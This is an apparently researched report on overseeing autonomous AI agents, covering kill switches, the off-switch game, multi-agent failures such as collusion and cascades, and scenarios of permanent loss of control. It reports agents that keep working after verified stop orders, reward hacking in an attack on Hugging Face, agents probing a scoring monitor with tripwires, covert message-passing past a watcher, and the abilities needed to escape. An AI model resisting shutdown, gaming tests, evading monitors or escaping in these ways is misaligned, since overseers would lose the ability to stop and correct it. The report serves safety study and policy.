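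Human monitoring works as long as a person can follow what the agent is doing and react in time. A coding agent destroyed PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and some logs from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. Companies therefore use other AI systems as monitors. Bengio and colleagues recommend that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reports. A person must still decide what an alarm means, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff misjudged one that could have led them to the problem.

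People can stop an agent without its cooperation by ending its process or withdrawing its passwords, whereas telling it to stop works only if it complies. An agent is interruptible if people can pause, redirect or stop it at any point without it being able to prevent this. The stop mechanism must therefore be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends a kill switch on a separate control system, and Huawei forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program.

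Stopping an agent all at once can also cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through a batch of payments may have marked invoices as paid before sending the money. IBM researchers have proposed a "containment ladder" that begins by slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. As runs grow longer, there is also more to stop. For example, ending the agent Ash's own process might not have stopped the two background programs it had left running.

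In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when told to. They inserted stop requests at ten points in recordings of agents' work and gave the model under test a tool for checking that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, seven recent models failed to stop at rates of 0.8 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions of real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9 per cent of trials on the first benchmark and 11.7 per cent on the second, so its low failure rate on one kind of programming task did not carry over to another.

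Some agents continued even after the tool had confirmed the stop request, often explaining that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a stop request mentioned that the token budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to apply its fix before the budget ran out. These explanations may not be the real reasons the agents continued. The models were also responding to recordings of work, mostly done by other agents.

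In earlier trials without the checking tool, agents resisted much more often. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, but in none when it could verify the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Claude Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. An agent that readily obeys its owner is also easy for a stranger to shut down if it cannot check who is asking.

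### The off-switch game

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it cannot complete its task once somebody switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple mathematical game to study when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone.

The agent is considering an action and wants whatever is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

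- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

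If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is still worth 4.6. Above an error rate of about 43 per cent, the agent does better to switch itself off.

The more confident the agent is, the less human error it will tolerate. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so it should defer only when the person errs less than about 18 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 2 per cent. An agent certain that the action is good expects 10 from acting and 10 − 10e from deferring. It gains nothing by deferring even to a person who never errs, because that person would only approve what it already planned. If there is any chance of human error, disabling the switch is better by its own calculation.

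Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the general incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the person, E is the agent's expectation, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The second term is the value of the agent's best choice without the person. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. In their own model of human error, mistakes do less harm than with a fixed e, because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

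The result suggests that engineers should build agents that are uncertain about their goals. But an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A person's objection also isn't always worth obeying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

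A more serious objection is that the person is the agent's only source of information in the game. An agent that could learn about people's wishes in other ways might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. It would also have less reason to defer as it learned more. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the result also depends on the agent having a correct model of what people might want. An agent whose model leaves out the possibility that a supplier's goods arrived broken can become certain that paying the invoice is right.

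The game also provides little direct evidence about current agents. Engineers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than giving it an explicit list of possible goals with probabilities attached, so researchers have to test whether it behaves like the uncertain agent in the game.

### Later work on the shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy six assumptions will try to prevent the press if it expects a better result with the button unpressed, and will try to cause it if it expects a worse one.

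Thornley's proposed solution, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it is neutral between longer and shorter runs. This does not require uncertainty about goals. The agent could still prefer earning €100 in an hour to earning €50 in an hour, but have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day. It would then have no reason to spend effort on keeping itself running.

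Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results, not whether it interfered with the button. An agent could instead be like a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad also argues that proposed technical solutions make agents perform worse, imposing a high "safety tax", so developers should know how common resistance to shutdown is before adopting them.

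He is similarly cautious about experiments. In the most comprehensive one he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that even clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three models they tested.

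Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the result. The newer tests partly support this, since agents complied far more often when they could verify who was asking. But some agents confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and kept working, which unclear authority cannot explain. Because these failures were rare and the tasks were ordinary programming, they are a reason to keep the off-switch outside the agent's control, but they do not establish that an agent would fight to keep running.

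### Stopping is not undoing

Suppose the clerk stops the payment agent one minute after it has sent €7,000 to a fraudster. This prevents further payments but does not reverse that one. If the bank has not processed the transfer, she may be able to cancel it. Otherwise she depends on the receiving bank to freeze the money before the fraudster moves it.

Now suppose the agent has published a supplier's bank details on a public website. The clerk can delete the page, but not the copies others have made. The firm could replace a lost payment with €7,000 of its own money, but it can't make published information secret again. In a similar case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

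Reversing an agent's actions is more practical inside a firm's own systems. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group together. Reversal becomes harder the longer the agent runs, because other people build on what it did. If the agent corrupts a database on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, restoring the copy from before the error also removes three days of genuine orders.

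Actions that reach outside the firm are usually easier to delay than to reverse. The firm could hold every payment for four hours and save every public message as a draft. The delay helps only if somebody reviews the payments and drafts in time, which again depends on the clerk's attention. Delay also reduces the speed for which the firm bought the agent.

### Open research on rollback, reasoning and retirement

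Research on rollback needs to establish, before an agent acts, which of its actions it can reverse. A list of reversible commands is not enough, because a deleted file can be restored only while a backup exists. Two steps that are harmless on their own can also have a permanent effect together, as when an agent moves a private file into a folder and later makes the folder public. Researchers could test rollback by letting agents make mistakes in a simulated firm and measuring how much of the original state people can restore after an hour, a day and a week.

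People also need to understand what went wrong, and even a complete log may not make that clear. An agent's chain of thought can help, but Anthropic's research suggests that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. One proposal would give reviewers a short packet containing the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and the rules it was supposed to follow. Google DeepMind researchers warn that attackers could exploit people's trust in automated systems by producing harmless-looking summaries. A useful experiment would be to plant a wrong payment and compare how often reviewers find it with the packet, the full log or neither.

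Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents to future work, but they list the tasks involved, including withdrawing passwords and keys, ending subagents and background jobs, releasing rented servers, deleting or exporting data, and preserving evidence for audits. Some of these tasks conflict. A firm should delete an agent's memory to protect its suppliers' details, but an investigator may need that memory to explain a missing payment. The firm should also withdraw the payment agent's access to the bank first, in case a job the agent scheduled keeps sending money.

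## What happens when many autonomous agents interact?

Permissions, approvals and off-switches usually apply to one agent inside one firm, so they can all work as intended and still miss a danger that comes from other people's agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that offered a biology textbook for $24 million in 2011 because each kept adjusting its price in response to the other.

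Suppose two programs sell the same book online. One always charges slightly less than its rival, and the other always charges 27 per cent more. Either rule is harmless against a bookseller who sets prices by hand. Together they multiply the price by about 1.27 in each round, so a $100 book passes $24 million after about 52 rounds. Testing either program alone would not reveal this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that safety tests of single AI agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents.

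### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions don't fit together. For example, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. The experiment shows that training each agent to follow sensible local rules can make a pair of agents worse at coordinating, but the failure rates don't predict accidents on real roads because the researchers chose incompatible rules on purpose.

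Conflict arises between agents with different goals when they reach one outcome although another available outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose five fishing boats, each run by an agent, share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Each boat can take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 14, only 30 tonnes remain, which grow to 60, and the boats empty the lake the next month. This can happen even when every agent does what its owner asked. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on scenarios of this kind in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark. Even with the best model, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

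An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a more dangerous conflict between two states' cybersecurity agents. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects the network better than waiting. Although each agent serves its own government, the two could escalate a dispute that neither government wanted to.

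Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set their prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised profit margins by 28 per cent in areas with two competing stations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in such areas rose after both stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had. If margins had risen only because the software predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too.

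Seven risk factors make the three failures more likely.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent knows about a fault and hides it, or two honest agents miss a good deal because neither can check what the other claims |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads to the agents that use its output |
| Selection pressures | Firms keep the agents that earn most, which may be the most deceptive or aggressive |
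| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other get into a feedback loop, like the textbook sellers |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they carry out a threat that they made by mistake |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires an ability or pursues a goal that none of its members has alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker hijacks one agent to reach others, or divides a forbidden task into parts that look harmless |

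Better models may reduce miscoordination, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues expect them to help less with conflict and collusion, where a more capable agent may be better at serving its owner at other people's expense.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, interacting programs disrupted American financial markets within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares in the United States.

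Prices had been volatile all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

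High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These programs are designed to keep their holdings near a target, so they soon started selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3 per cent. The programs then passed the same contracts among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The index fell another 1.7 per cent in that time. Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day.

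The fund's program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program aimed to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by reselling contracts to one another, it aimed to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had appeared. Both kinds of program followed their instructions, but each made the other's behaviour more harmful.

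At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. By then the crash had spread to other markets through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". SIPRI puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion, but prices rebounded the same afternoon, and the lasting losses fell mainly on people who had sold near the bottom.

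The regulators took almost five months to publish their full findings on a crash that lasted minutes. Their task would have been even harder if the programs had been general-purpose agents, because the evidence would have been scattered across email accounts and the private logs of many companies.

### Learning to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that several pricing programs competing in a simulated market charged high prices, though nobody had programmed them to. The programs could not communicate, and each had access only to recent prices and its own profit. Customers preferred cheaper products but did not all switch to the cheapest one, and each unit cost the same to make regardless of how many a firm sold.

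The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program keeps a table with a score, Q(s, p), for charging price p after seeing recent prices s. When it has tried a price, it updates the score:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q(s′))

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, δ is the weight on future profit, and best Q(s′) is the highest score available at the new set of prices, s′. Because the score includes future profit, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but reduces later profit by more.

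For example, two firms might each earn 100 a week at competitive prices and 150 if both charge more. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 180 for one week. If the rival then cuts its own prices for three weeks, the first firm earns 80 in each of those weeks. Its total over the four weeks is 420, compared with 600 if it had kept its price high. Calvano and colleagues' programs consistently learned to charge above competitive prices and to punish price cuts in this way, before gradually returning to the higher price. They also did this when the researchers changed the number of firms, gave them different costs or made demand uncertain.

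*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the programs needed about a million steps to learn to collude, while German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take 114 years. The paper also finds that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster, but only in some runs.

Other researchers doubt that the result applies to real shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes experiments in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained programs into a different market, and others in which it never appeared because the programs tried enough random prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and warns against treating every high price as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains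 that programs can also reach high prices without a threat of punishment. These objections weaken Calvano and colleagues' simulation as a prediction, but they don't affect the evidence from German petrol stations. That evidence is stronger on whether customers paid more than on how it happened, because profit margins don't show what the software had learned.

### Language models in groups

Agents built on language models have learned about bargaining, threats and price wars from their training text, so they may not need extensive trial and error to discover a strategy. They can also exchange messages, which lets them coordinate but lets mistakes spread from one agent to another.

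In one of their own experiments, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. GPT-3.5 then answered ten factual questions about each article, using only the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent at first to less than 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers at each step. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a funny version for teenagers can reasonably leave out details, but a purchase order passed through eight agents would need to keep them.

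Other experiments gave models a reason to compete or hide something. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models escalated conflicts to some degree, even from a neutral start. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one model to pass a secret to another inside ordinary-looking text while a third model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to hide the message, so the experiment measured ability rather than inclination.

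These models are all old now, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current agents. Still, GPT-4's higher score suggests that secret communication becomes easier as models improve. Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from incidents and small studies. OpenAI's agents used their message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, whereas two agents in *Agents of Chaos* agreed on a safer policy. Contact between agents can spread caution as well as bad behaviour, and no published figure shows which is more common.

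### When one failure causes others

A simple model shows how quickly connected agents could become dangerous. Suppose each failing agent causes R further failures on average. One initial failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When R rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the total damage quadruples from 5 to 20. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, so a failure can keep spreading until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

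R is the number of agents that receive a faulty output multiplied by the chance that each of them fails because of it. More connections between agents increase the number that receive the output. The chance of failure rises when agents trust each other's messages without checking them, share tools or memory, or work too fast for a person to step in.

Using the same few models everywhere also raises R, because a message that misleads one agent is likely to mislead others like it. Suppose every agent sends its work to ten others, and a faulty message causes a failure in 5 per cent of recipients with a different model from the sender's and 12 per cent of those with the same model. If two of the ten recipients share the sender's model, R is 0.64 and the expected total is about 3 failures. With six, R is 0.92 and the total is 12.5. With eight, R is 1.06 and the failure can spread without limit.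 These percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones would be useful research.

The number of failures in a chain also varies widely around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (a simple model of random counts) with mean R = 0.95, about 39 per cent of initial failures cause no others. The average chain still contains 20 failures because a few chains are very long, and the standard deviation is 87. A firm could see many small incidents, conclude that its agents were well contained, and then have an incident that spread to hundreds of agents.

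The model leaves out failures with a common cause. Imagine 1,000 payment agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day. If they all run on the same AI model and fail only together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100, on average. The average number of failures per day is the same, but a bank that can correct ten wrong payments a day may be unable to correct 1,000. None of these failures caused another, so R would be zero and the model would show no danger. It also treats all failures as equally serious and keeps R constant, although people may disconnect their agents once they hear of a problem.

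### Testbeds, shared monitoring and circuit breakers

Researchers could study these dangers in simulated markets and offices, provided they check the simulations against real events. For example, a simulated petrol market should produce higher margins when both stations adopt pricing software, but not when only one does. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its predictions about newer agents. Researchers could similarly check simulations of financial agents against the trading records from the Flash Crash.

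The agents in these tests should come from different companies, as they will in real use. SIPRI says that no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents behave together. It proposes neutral test environments to which several laboratories would contribute models. Commercial secrecy is an obstacle, because a company may not want a rival to study its unreleased agent.

Monitoring has the same problem. If a faulty message makes two of each firm's 100 agents fail, every firm may dismiss its two failures as bad luck. Someone who could see 50 firms would notice 100 similar failures on the same day. Firms could report such failures to a neutral body, but it should not share one competitor's prices with another, since that could help them collude.

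*Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Idowu and colleagues that looks for ways to apply human measures against collusion, such as audits, penalties and leniency for whistleblowers, to AI agents. This is difficult because an agent can change its identity, investigators may not be able to tell which agent started a scheme, and agents may adapt to whatever the monitors look for. Useful cooperation can also resemble collusion. Two delivery agents save fuel if they agree to share a van, but they harm customers if they also agree on a price. Reading agents' messages would help less if the agents could hide their meaning, as GPT-4 did.

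A circuit breaker pauses activity when something looks wrong. After the Flash Crash, the *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices moved too violently. A breaker prevents more failures if it acts quickly. In the spreading model at R = 1.5, stopping the spread after three rounds limits the expected total to about 8 failures, while stopping it after ten allows about 171.

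Companies have built some limits of this kind into their products. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic restricts how far its managed agents can pass work down a chain and how many can run in one session. Tencent's Cube Sandbox gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, so that one failure cannot spread through the machine they share. These limits don't cover an agent that sends a bad invoice to another company. Researchers still need to learn which signals should trigger a wider halt, how often such a halt would interrupt harmless work, and whether stopping many agents at once would cause new problems. For example, if every supplier's agent paused on the same morning, the clerks who took over might have more work than they could handle.

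In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026), Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million in grants with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. The call covers testbeds, the behaviour of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and the oversight of agents in use. Projects can receive up to $1 million each and last one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Applications closed on 8 August and the funders planned to choose the winners in autumn, so most results will not arrive before late 2027.

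Part of the case for this research comes from one of its funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' report, funded SIPRI's essay and helped to launch the grants. The report and the essay may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Are competition, diversity and market rules enough?

Businesses already have reasons to prevent many of these failures. A firm whose agents lose money will replace them, customers can leave a shop that charges too much, and regulators have long experience with price-fixing and unstable markets. Even the Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of these problems and asks applicants to explain why commercial interests would not solve the one they want to study.

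Competition reduces the danger of high prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes simulations in which profits fell quickly as the number of firms grew, although they stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms. Many local markets have far fewer than ten sellers. Competition does little to prevent harm to outsiders, however. If a hijacked payment agent sends bad invoices to other firms, its owner bears only part of the cost, so the owner has too little reason to pay for prevention.

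Diversity among agents has mixed effects. The same review describes a test in which a more advanced pricing program exploited a simpler one instead of colluding with it, which was better for customers than a shared high price but bad for the firm with the simpler program. Using different models also makes it less likely that all agents fail at once. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because Toloka found that models from rival companies often failed the same office tasks in the same way. Diversity can also cause miscoordination, as with the two driving models, which failed because they had learned different rules. Giving both the same rule would have solved the problem. Agents therefore need common standards for working together, but they should run on different models so that one flaw does not affect them all.

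Existing law covers people who use software to carry out a price-fixing agreement. In the American case Topkins, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to apply them. But according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices are generally lawful if programs arrive at them without communicating. The paper also warns that tests that look for punishment of price cuts can miss high prices that arise without such punishment. One proposed remedy is a statistical audit of the data a pricing program collects, which would not require proof of an agreement.

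Market rules work best on an exchange, where one operator sees every order and can stop all trading in seconds. Even there, the price fall on 6 May 2010 spread to other markets before the exchange halted trading. The case for relying on such rules is weakest for agents that deal with one another by email, through websites and over payment systems, because no single operator can see all their activity or stop it.

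## Could autonomous agents pass out of human control for good?

In the incidents described so far, somebody could eventually close an account, cut a connection or halt trading. In a loss of control, AI systems would operate outside human control and people would have no clear way to regain it. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

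People could also lose influence gradually, by handing over more and more decisions, but that would not require any agent to escape.

### Four premises

The usual argument for taking an escape seriously has four premises:

1. An agent pursues a goal that differs from what people intended.
2. Gaining resources and continuing to run would help it reach that goal.
3. It is able to do both.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

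Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the chance of the whole chain is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₂ is the chance of the second premise given the first, and so on. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance gets 66 per cent for the conclusion. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is one in 10,000. Moderate disagreements about the premises therefore become much larger disagreements about the conclusion, which may be one reason expert opinion varies so widely.

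The formula describes a single agent. If a million agents each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of escaping for good, the chance of at least one escape would be 63 per cent. Real agents' chances are not independent, because many agents run on the same model and people can learn from a failed attempt before the next one. These numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured the four probabilities.

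### A goal that nobody intended

There is already good evidence that agents can pursue goals their developers did not intend. The clearest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score on a test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of scientists who advise the United Nations, devoted its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the attack. The brief calls it "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control. It also explains how training can produce misaligned behaviour through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself.

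An agent that is only trying to pass a test, however, has nothing further to pursue when the test ends. *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is mostly about goals without such an end. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, the report defines a persistent agent as one that runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal it can complete, and a sovereign agent as one that pursues its own survival indefinitely. The agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 were persistent. CNAS is more worried about sovereign agents, which Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes as "agents that never stop".

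So there is much better evidence for misaligned goals that last as long as a task than for ones that outlast it.

### Why an agent might keep itself running

An agent has the same reason to gather money and computers as it has to resist shutdown, since doing either helps with almost any goal. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in Science, applies this reasoning to agents that plan far ahead. Suppose developers train an agent to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number they send it for good work. People can withhold the reward as long as they control it, so an agent that plans well enough can expect more reward if it takes control of the source and keeps people from interfering, if it gets the chance.

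One objection is that a model rewarded for something will not necessarily pursue the reward itself. Training may instead leave it with habits that happened to score well, such as being helpful or writing tidy code. However, the July agents put great effort into working out how the scoring program behaved, which is some evidence for Cohen and colleagues' view.

An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how long its goal lasts. Suppose an agent earns €100 a day towards its goal, and securing a hidden copy of itself would cost €5,000. If the task ends in a week, the copy would cost more than the €700 the agent could still earn. If the agent expects to work for another three years, a shutdown would cost it more than €100,000, so the copy would be a good investment. A task with a clear end and a small budget therefore gives an agent little reason to avoid shutdown.

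Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* reports three ways CNAS says an agent could become sovereign. Someone might tell it to survive, or give it a task so long or difficult that it never finishes. Or it might conclude that staying in operation is the best way to do its job. Only the third fits the reasoning above, because in the other two a person gives the agent a reason to keep running, either deliberately or through careless instructions.

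The July incident is weak evidence of agents trying to preserve themselves. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents that planted hidden tripwires to find out whether a scoring program was monitoring them, and passed the results to other agents. They understood that this could end their own runs, and one wrote, "Sacrifice rational." The article warns against reading loyalty or fear of death into this. A simpler explanation is that an agent with many copies has little reason to protect any particular one. That is only partly reassuring, because a group of agents could keep going while its members accepted shutdown one by one. Tests that check whether a single agent stops on command would miss this.

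In such tests, recent models usually obey a verified order to stop. But the United Nations panel concluded in an earlier report, quoted by the news outlet Rudaw, that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

### Could an agent get what it needs?

CNAS divides sovereignty into seven abilities, which Hermes lists. An agent that can keep its own model and computers running and change its own goals has "minimal" sovereignty. Adding the other five makes its sovereignty "expanded". The table compares these abilities with the evidence from the incidents and experiments described earlier.

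| Ability | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its own model and computers running | Experimental agents such as Automaton pay for servers from a wallet | A verified case of an agent covering all its costs for months |
| Change its own goals | OpenClaw agents can rewrite their operating instructions | An agent that adopts survival as a lasting goal without being told to |
| Acquire resources | OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers | Resources that agents keep after the owners notice |
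| Build up a population of copies | Models complete many of the necessary steps in simplified tests | Copies that spread and last on real networks |
| Coordinate with other agents | About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board | Coordination that survives when people close the shared service |
| Resist shutdown | Some agents keep working after a verified order to stop | Resistance that works when people cut off the computer or passwords |
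| Improve itself | Agents save new procedures and edit their own code | Improvement that lasts without damaging earlier skills |

Agents have shown some form of nearly every ability they would need to escape human control for good, but never all of them together. OpenAI supplied the computers that ran the July agents' models, and it could have ended every run.

Tests of self-replication measure whether a model can complete the separate steps of copying itself to a new machine and continuing to run there. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the success rate on its tasks had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. Models have improved since then, so current ones would probably score higher on the same tasks.

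If an escape took six steps and an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each one, it would complete all six about 5 per cent of the time, not 60 per cent. Its chance would be higher if it could retry failed steps without anyone noticing, but not if it lost its access after the first failure. Each step would also be harder if somebody were trying to prevent it.

CNAS writes in its report, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." This leaves open whether one exists. CNAS acknowledges that agents had limited abilities when Conway launched in February 2026, but argues that they have advanced considerably since. They have, but mostly at tasks such as programming and finding security flaws, not at earning money.

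### Would anyone stop it in time?

The July attack lasted for days, and OpenAI took another week to connect it to its own tests. People regained control, but the United Nations panel points out that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could control more capable ones. It adds that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide its actions. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

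Satya Thallam, writing in Lawfare, is among those who mainly blame badly configured tests. Dog Shirt Daily's *Today’s Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time* also quotes him as saying that attackers advance faster than defenders because people "don't ever keep up" with security. If he is right, an agent looking for a badly protected system will usually find one. His explanation makes it look more likely that an agent would escape through human carelessness rather than its own cleverness.

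An organisation can check in advance whether it can stop its agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which tests whether agents told to stop have lost access to every system and are doing nothing further. It advises running the drill on whole groups of agents. A successful drill shows that the organisation can stop agents on its own systems, but it does not cover copies running elsewhere, which the organisation might not know about. The United Nations panel warns that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern.

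### Tests that are safe or informative, but perhaps not both

Cohen and colleagues argue that once an agent plans well enough, developers cannot both safely and reliably test whether it would escape human control. If the agent has a real opportunity to escape, the test itself could cause the disaster. If it has no real opportunity and can tell, a misaligned agent has every reason to behave well, so testers learn little from its good behavior. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this type.

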